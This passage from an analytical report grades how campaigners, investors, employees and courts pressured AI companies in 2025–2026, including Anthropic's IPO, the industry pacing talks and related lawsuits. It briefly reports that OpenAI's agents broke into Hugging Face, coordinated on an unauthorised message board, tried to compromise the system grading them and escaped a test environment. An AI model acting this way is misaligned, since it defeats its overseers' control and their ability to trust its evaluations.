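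These warnings, like the prospectus's warning about data centres, are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers worry about, because lawyers write such lists to limit liability. Risks fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, and Jay Ritter, a scholar of IPOs, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic even warned of harm both from taking political positions and from failing to take one. The warnings don't include probabilities, so readers can't tell from them which risks would change a decision.

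The list includes criticism of Anthropic's executives, which had already happened. Anthropic was also more specific than some other companies have been. Gizmodo pointed out that the filing covering Grok, the chatbot SpaceX now owns, mentioned a possible backlash against Grok's behaviour but apparently not opposition to AI itself. Anthropic also admitted that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. So insurance may not make up the difference when the damage exceeds a company's assets.

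### The campaign against the listing

The most prominent investor to object was Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds with about $330 billion in assets. In a letter to Amodei that became public on 15 October, he urged Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had dealt with its safety and governance problems. Levine argued that Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down, should apply the same prudence to the timing of the IPO, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. He also warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could lower the share price.

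New York City Comptroller Levine had very little to threaten Anthropic with. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that the city's funds held $7 million in Anthropic through private equity. That is about 0.002% of the funds' assets. The funds also track the Russell 3000, an index of US companies, so they would have to buy Anthropic's shares once it joined the index, which makes a threat not to invest hard to believe.

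24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contacted Levine by the next day, but gives no outcome. On the day his letter became public, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get the same level of access as its staff. The letter probably didn't cause the announcement. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026) reports that Amodei had proposed in September that outside auditors be brought into the leading companies, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

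Protesters had less access and a wider range of demands. On 9 and 10 November, Stop Funding Billionaires, a coalition of unions, student groups and community organisations, gathered outside Anthropic's offices in New York and San Francisco to demand that it cancel the IPO. They mainly objected that index funds would put workers' retirement savings into an expensive, speculative stock. They brought a Jenga tower almost two metres tall to illustrate the risk of a collapse. Police in New York arrested five people.

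The mechanism they described is real. Index funds have to buy what their index includes, and several indexes can admit a very large company five trading days after its debut. But the amounts are small at first. The fund manager Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its fund covering the whole US market, or $50 to $150 of a $100,000 investment. That could grow as insiders sell more of their shares. The coalition might have done better to press the companies that compile the indexes. The company behind the S&P 500, the index retirement plans use most, had decided in June to keep requiring 12 months of trading and a record of profits, so Anthropic probably can't join before late 2027.

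On 17 November members of StopAI, which wants to end the development of advanced AI, sang outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment (KALW, *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026). Two days later, as Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested at least four people who had tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square (Wilkins, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, 2026). One of those arrested demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout if the market crashed (Common Dreams, *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*).

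Two more rallies took place in San Francisco that day. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human involvement. StopAI then blocked the entrance, and police cited four people, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said of the share sale, "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. Campaigners were asking Anthropic to cancel the sale, stop a kind of research and protect pensions, and no single concession could satisfy all three demands. The cage-free groups, by contrast, had agreed on one demand before they began campaigning publicly.

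Protesters could not affect the sale on the day of the debut, because Anthropic was due to set the price the evening before. Fioretti and colleagues found the same mistake in timing at annual meetings. The coverage may still help the groups recruit. The protests of 9 and 10 November and Levine's letter came early enough, but investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was offering.

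If investors order k times the shares on sale, campaigners have to drive away more than 1 − 1/k of the orders before any shares go unsold. If k is 3, for example, that is two thirds of the orders. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $90.4 billion, including a private sale of shares at the same time, so at k = 3 campaigners would have had to drive away about $181 billion of orders. Even an investor with all of New York City's pension money would have struggled to make a difference.

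Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. Its value briefly reached $2 trillion and was about $1.7 trillion after the debut.

### Do investors mainly push for speed?

Many safety campaigners would expect investors to work against them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, worried that being a public company would increase the pressure on Anthropic to keep its competitive lead. The prospectus partly supports his concern. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless its models increasingly help build their successors, and will not slow down on its own. Revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but thezvi notes that prediction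 market estimates of the company's value still fell by around 4% on the news.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers, worth about $895 billion, will also make it very hard for the company to pause, whatever its shareholders want. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and at that rate it would need more than 13 years of revenue to cover them. Many of these costs are fixed, while most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models.

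But Anthropic made those commitments while it was still private, so the listing did not create the pressure. OpenAI's investors also pushed it to restructure long before it planned to sell shares to the public. The founders' 50.1% protects them from shareholders who want more speed as well as from those who want less. Anthropic was also not short of cash. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The listing could help campaigners a little, because Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and investors can sue it if it misleads them.

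Investors' interests also depend on what else they own. Someone who holds only Anthropic shares loses money when a rival overtakes the company. An index fund that also holds Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft loses much less, because some of the business moves to companies it already owns shares in. But an accident that discredited the whole industry would hurt all of the fund's AI holdings. Competitive pressure therefore largely disappears from such an investor's C in the cost comparison, and the investor should prefer a slowdown that covers every developer to one that covers Anthropic alone. Levine's letter made poor use of this interest because it asked a single company to postpone a share sale.

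For now, the argument about speed is mostly right. The investors with enough money to influence a developer have mainly wanted growth, and those who asked for caution had small stakes or few votes. Index funds may become the exception, but they would have to ask several companies for the same thing at once.

### Grading the investors' pressure

The AI resolutions get a 1, because boards replied to them but changed little that can be traced to the votes. Levine also gets a 1 for receiving a reply. The protests get a 0, because the listing went ahead on schedule and there is no sign that Anthropic answered them.

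| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI resolutions at large technology companies, 2023 to 2025 | Investors | One vote a year | 1 | None of those described passed; exclusion easier since 2025 |
| Levine's request that Anthropic pause its IPO | Investors | One day to first contact | 1; 0 on the pause itself | City's funds due to become shareholders through the index |
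| Protests against Anthropic's listing | Reputation and investors | No response in the ten days before trading began | 0 | Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq since 19 November |
| Private engagement by one investment manager, 1999 to 2009, for comparison | Investors | A year and a half on average | Success in 18% of cases, mostly not about technology | Study complete |

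## The AI companies' talks on slowing down, 2026

Slowing development is the most demanding thing campaigners have asked of AI companies, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. Fear of being overtaken had already led developers to weaken much less demanding promises. Even so, on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business spoke in favour of pacing the industry. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had made some changes, but no company had accepted an enforceable limit on how fast it develops AI.

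### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to allow itself to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

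Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had contained a similar clause in a footnote since October 2024. The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Under the old text, Anthropic had to stop training a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new text separates the steps Anthropic will take whatever others do from the steps it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model while it has a significant lead, but not if competitors are close behind.

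Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, since one company's pause prevents little if a rival finishes a similar model a few months later. However, every developer can make the same argument, and each company that relaxes its rules gives the next one a reason to do the same. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival slows this process but does not stop it.

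In effect, these clauses are conditional commitments in reverse, because they let OpenAI and Anthropic retreat if their rivals do.

### What campaigners asked for

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Days later Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London with a narrower demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models, the most capable ones, if the other leading developers did the same. In March 2026 about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, asking each chief executive to make the same conditional commitment.

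Trazzi's request was better designed than Reichstadter's, because a company that stops along with its rivals does not fall behind them. Executives also found it easier to answer. Google DeepMind responded to the hunger strike with a general assurance about safety, but when an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so. Amodei told an audience there that he would also prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to reach.

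In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from a way to slow down or briefly stop dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. It suggested a system for governments and developers to decide together when to do so. The accompanying pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter commentary, dismissed it on the grounds that one of them never would.

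A small calculation shows how much force this objection has. Let n be the number of rivals who must join and q the chance that any one of them does. If they decide independently, the pledge takes effect with probability

qⁿ

With four rivals, each 80% likely to join, the chance that all of them join is about 41%. If each is only 50% likely, it falls to about 6%. So a company can expect to lose little by making a conditional commitment, even when the pause would be ruinous. Such commitments are therefore easy to win but weak on their own. These figures assume that the rivals decide independently, which they probably don't. Campaigners hope that each public pledge will make the remaining companies more likely to join, much as each supermarket that promised cage-free eggs made the others look worse.

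### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

OpenAI disclosed in the second half of July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and had tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI paused one stage of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model.

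About a week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

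The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired this wording because people could sign without agreeing that the time to use the tools had come. The letter therefore drew wide support, but signing it did not mean that a person wanted a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved.

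The share of staff who signed varied by company. A count that thezvi reproduces, using LinkedIn's staff numbers, gives 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). SpaceX's AI staff were notably absent. The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the petition was partly a way for managers to speak together without committing their companies.

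On 12 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was a fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

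Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

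The evaluators matter to the other two steps because no company will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks.

Altman replied within hours. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces, he agreed about pacing, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and promised to bring in evaluators on the same terms. Hassabis backed the general direction. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased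 model to build the next one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model was FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. By 28 September the planned body had a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA has power over brokers largely because federal law requires most of them to join, but no law requires AI developers to join the planned body, so any company that dislikes a standard could leave.

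### What the companies have done since

The most visible joint step came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Musk compared it to "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company grading its own.

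AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the signatories already had safety teams, external evaluations and some board oversight, and that they had publicly demanded far more than the accord contains. The accord has no speed limit or penalties, and it had no deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. The companies then agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It will be easy to check whether the companies have appointed auditors, but harder to tell how much the auditors can see.

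OpenAI's pauses went further than the accord. Its agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September, and it paused training for a second time, according to a headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 28 September it also held back the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because it did not meet safety standards in internal tests, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reported. These were costly decisions for a company planning a stock market listing. But they were responses to particular failures, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals or promise a slower pace in general.

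Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but says neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, examined internal data and interviewed staff. Two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

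On 30 November Anthropic announced a short but real slowdown. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's alignment. More than 100 staff moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also won't use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable during the 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt.

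Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. Tech Trenches is more sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic can verify either the original start date or the new one. Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, so the news was only partly new. The company also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably genuine, because a false statement in a prospectus would expose Anthropic to legal action.

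The company's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so it is hard to tell whether the rise is evidence that a short delay costs a developer little.

A better measure of competitive pressure is the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants everyone to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds its successors. He wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. If Amodei sincerely believes that at least 60 days are necessary, the difference of 46 days or more is roughly the extra delay Anthropic thinks it cannot accept while its rivals don't wait.

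Other executives asked for rules on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, observed that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

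### Antitrust law, Washington and Beijing

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in Northern California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, making the subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs rely mainly on the public exchanges of 12 September, when three rivals responded approvingly to Amodei on the same day.

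US antitrust law makes this a plausible threat. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive, and judge others by weighing their benefits against their harm. An agreement whose only purpose is to limit output falls into the first group. Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a pact to improve models more slowly in that group too, and that good safety reasons would then be unlikely to make it legal. The firm thinks companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but it is a shared timetable that would relieve the competitive pressure.

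The same problem affects the conditional commitment that Trazzi and the marchers wanted. An executive who says "we will stop if you stop" comes close to making competitors an offer, and the September plaintiffs treat public replies to such an offer as evidence of a deal. The plaintiffs may well lose, because the executives publicly agreed only on a general aim, with no date, limit or penalty. But even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence, which makes it harder for the company to concede.

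Amodei had anticipated this and asked for a narrow government waiver for safety discussions. But Altman said the work didn't need to wait for an exemption, and Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to cooperate on safety, according to Business Today. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules. A law that set one pace for all the companies would therefore avoid their objection.

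Hours before top tech firms signed an accord to police their own AI development, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg of Meta had also played down fears of runaway AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, but Amodei said the mechanism was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

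Trump's adviser David Sacks made a stronger argument against Amodei's plan, which he called "regulatory capture". Audits and evaluators are fixed costs, and a company with one family of models and billions in revenue can bear them far more easily than a business with a small custom model. This is a good reason to set a high threshold, as California did in SB 53, but not to leave the largest developers without rules.

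Chinese state media also rejected the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported the charge that the proposal was a "Cold War tactic". Critics could point to Amodei's wish to keep American export controls while negotiating with China. The two governments have nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is far from an agreement on the speed of AI development, but any such agreement would need a way for each side to learn about the other's incidents.

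### A lawsuit to stop all five companies

On 12 November four nonprofits went to court instead of negotiating. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits allege that the companies are putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of their property, including computers, in breach of California's unfair competition law (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names bioweapons and cyberattacks as the main dangers.

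Unlike the parents who sued over chatbots, the groups don't have to show that AI has injured anyone in particular. But California lets private plaintiffs bring such a claim only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers the models create. The companies will surely challenge this, since a nonprofit that works on technology would spend money on AI anyway.

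An order against all five companies would have two advantages over a voluntary slowdown. Each company would know that its main American rivals had stopped too, which would remove much of the competitive pressure. And because the companies would be obeying a judge, subscribers could not accuse them of agreeing among themselves to slow down. But Chinese developers and some American ones could continue. A state judge also seems unlikely to halt an industry of this size based on forecasts, though the judge might order something smaller, such as tighter security for tests.

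The plaintiffs draw heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly". That is fair, since a company that admits such a danger should expect to be held to the admission. But it also gives executives a reason to be less frank, a worry Johnston raised about campaigns that quote them. The companies did not immediately comment. The case was only three weeks old at the start of December and has changed nothing so far.

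### What moved the companies

The incidents are the most likely cause of the talks. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons, and OpenAI stopped training after each of its escapes. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, so the danger no longer looked like one company's carelessness. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin also credits incidents and researchers' warnings with bringing the issue into public debate, but doubts that the industry's incentives allow a slowdown.

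But the incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic called for an option to pause in June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack. By then the company was already thinking about Amodei's other reason, AI's growing role in building AI. His view of earlier campaigns confirms that he changed his mind because of the technology. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made "little sense" then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time.

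Employees probably mattered too, since they are hard to replace. By late November many at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to the Axios reporting in Ya Libnan. The companies responded in the order of their signature rates on the petition. Anthropic, with 9.8%, promised evaluators first, and OpenAI, with 3.3%, followed the same day. Google offered little of its own. Three companies are too few to prove anything, and Anthropic attracts worried people anyway.

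Fear of regulation may explain why the companies wanted to be seen acting. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for weeks before it disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, and California was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. AI Central reports that OpenAI also dropped its opposition to California safety bills that month. A company that expects regulation has good reason to prefer rules that it helped write and that bind its rivals.

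The commercial explanation is popular with critics, and the timing supports it. Amodei's first essay appeared about six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, and a freeze would suit whichever company was ahead. But some of Amodei's proposals don't fit this explanation well. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he does not want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawyers would have asked for both protections. His position could still partly serve Anthropic's interests, and a rule is not bad just because it would benefit a company.

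The clearest evidence of campaigners' influence is the petition. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode a year earlier. Amodei then took the petition's title as his slogan and linked to its website. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that even the antitrust plaintiffs date the alleged agreement back to the petition. So outsiders helped employees make a careful request together, and within seven weeks a chief executive had used its language to make a larger one. Amodei had signed the petition himself, which suggests that it gave him cover more than it persuaded him.

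I see no comparable record linking the hunger strikes and marches to the talks. Four months later, Hassabis gave the answer Trazzi wanted, but to a journalist. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so the companies have moved towards slower progress without accepting the protesters' central demand. The protests may have helped in ways that leave no record, for example by making a 60-day limit sound moderate.

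### Grading the talks

The evaluators get a 2 because Anthropic changed its practice, even if it has not yet given them all the access it promised. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses also get a 2, but the campaigners can claim little credit for them. The accord gets a 1 until the companies hire the auditors. Nothing gets a 3, since no law, contract or court order limits how fast anyone develops AI.

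| Pressure | Lever | Delay | Response grade | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes and marches for a conditional pause, 2025 to 2026 | Reputation | About four months to Hassabis's answer; nine to Anthropic's call for an option to pause | 1, with no clear link to the protests | No joint commitment to pause |
| July petition, with two nonprofits' help | Employees | 46 days to the promise of evaluators | 2 on evaluators; 1 on tools for pacing | Evaluators at work in Anthropic; access incomplete, according to thezvi |
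| Companies' talks and the White House accord | Rival companies and the White House | 17 days from Amodei's essay to the accord | 1 | Deadlines on 31 December and 31 January; standards body still a plan |
| Incidents at OpenAI, for comparison | None; the company's own failures | Within weeks | 2 | Training paused twice; no general limit on speed |
| Nonprofits' suit to halt new models | Courts | None yet | 0 | Three weeks old; no order against the companies |
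| Subscribers' antitrust suit, against a slowdown | Courts | None yet | 0 | At an early stage; talks continued after it |

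## Which pressures worked, and in what order

Campaigners won something in most of the seven cases, but only officials and legislators imposed duties that a company could not drop on its own. The table lists the cases from the most binding response to the least. The costs are rough judgements and include business a company would lose to rivals. Cognition and Google have separate rows because they responded differently to similar requests.

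| Company and ask | Cost of the ask | Main lever | Other pressures | Delay | Response grade | Does the change stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: keep the charity in control | Moderate | Attorneys general who could block the plan | Musk's lawsuit, former staff, civic groups; investors pulling the other way | 25 days from petition to reversal; about 18 months from inquiry to agreements | 3 | Yes, though California is suing OpenAI under other laws |
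| Data centre developers: build elsewhere, or cover the costs | High for one site, low for the electricity pledges | Local officials who grant permits | State commissions, elections, the White House | About three months at Ashburn | 3 for denials; 2 for Amazon and Microsoft; 1 for the electricity pledges | Denials stand; Amazon's rezoning is pending |
| Character.AI and OpenAI: protect children | High for Character.AI, low for OpenAI | Families' lawsuits | Regulators, legislators, press | 34 days to OpenAI's parental controls; 372 to Character.AI's ban | 2, then 3 through new laws | Yes at OpenAI; Character.AI's buyer could drop the ban where the law allows |
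| Leading developers: slow down together | Very high for a company acting alone | Employees | Incidents, rivals, regulators, the White House | 46 days from petition to promise of evaluators | 2 on evaluators; 1 on the accord; 0 on an enforceable limit | Evaluators at work, without full access |
| OpenAI: limit or leave its Pentagon contract | Near zero for the surveillance wording, high for leaving | Customers and employees | Press, Anthropic's example | 3 days | 2 on surveillance wording; 0 on the rest | Apparently, but the full contract is unpublished |
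| Google: publish safety reports on time | Low | Reputation | Google's earlier promises; new laws approaching | 22 days to a short model card | 2 if press criticism hastened it; 1 for the parliamentarians' letter | Yes, and the law now requires reports |
| Cognition: publish a policy on testing its products | Low | Reputation | Almost none | 83 days to rules for customers | 1 | The rules stand; still no promise to test |
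| Anthropic: pause or cancel its listing | Very high | Investors | Protests | One day to a first contact | 1 for the contact; 0 on the listing | Anthropic listed on schedule |

### Safety policies by reputation and by law

The campaign against Cognition produced rules for customers, while SB 53 required every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Some companies now have both a voluntary safety policy and one required by law, which allows a closer comparison. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to stop training a model it could not make safe enough. Anthropic could revise the compliance framework too, but the law requires it to keep one.

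The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which no publicity campaign had achieved. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

But legislators had to ask for less than they first wanted. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 after the technology industry objected, and that SB 53 left out that bill's section on independent audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened SB 53 as well. The two bills together took about 19 months.

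Reputational pressure deserves some credit for SB 53, because companies had written their first frameworks in response to public and diplomatic pressure, and the law largely required them to continue. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that legislation can make a modest change last than that it can bring about a large one.

### OpenAI under three kinds of pressure

OpenAI faced pressure from attorneys general over its structure, from families over children's safety, and from customers and staff over the Pentagon. Its leaders were largely the same throughout. Only the attorneys general won terms that someone outside the company can enforce.

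OpenAI stood to lose far more from a state lawsuit than from the boycott. If there was even a 10% chance that a lawsuit would last past SoftBank's deadline, OpenAI's expected loss was $2 billion. If a tenth of the 2.5 million people QuitGPT counted had been paying $20 a month and stopped for a year, the boycott would have lost OpenAI $60 million in revenue.

QuitGPT thought it could do more damage. Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'* quotes its argument that ChatGPT's lead was "fragile" because the chatbot was losing market share and OpenAI was losing three times more than it earned. But a company losing that much depends more on its investors than on its subscribers. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Their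 consent mattered far more to OpenAI than the boycotters' goodwill.

The three groups are hard to compare because they asked for different things. The attorneys general also had 18 months to negotiate, and their main demands let investors keep most of what they wanted. The agreement did not protect OpenAI's safety teams. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The charity's committee can still halt a release, but it has fewer specialist teams to draw on.

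### Cheap asks and expensive ones

Requests that were easy to meet succeeded under almost any kind of pressure. OpenAI changed its surveillance clause under pressure from customers and staff, and introduced parental controls after a lawsuit. The main exception is Cognition, which could easily have agreed but faced almost no threat.

Expensive demands succeeded only when a court or an official backed them. Character.AI gave up teenage chat after a year of lawsuits and investigations, and Amazon gave up its Ashburn campus when it faced county supervisors who could have fought it for years. Campaigners who wanted OpenAI to leave the Pentagon contract, or to hand up to $300 billion to independent nonprofits, got nothing.

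The training pauses of autumn 2026 look like exceptions, since they were expensive and no authority ordered them. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident and Anthropic was taking a precaution, so neither pause is good evidence of what a campaign can win.

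When a demand is easy for a company to meet, it therefore matters little which pressure campaigners use, as long as the threat is real, but the choice matters a great deal when the demand is hard to meet.

### The order of the levers

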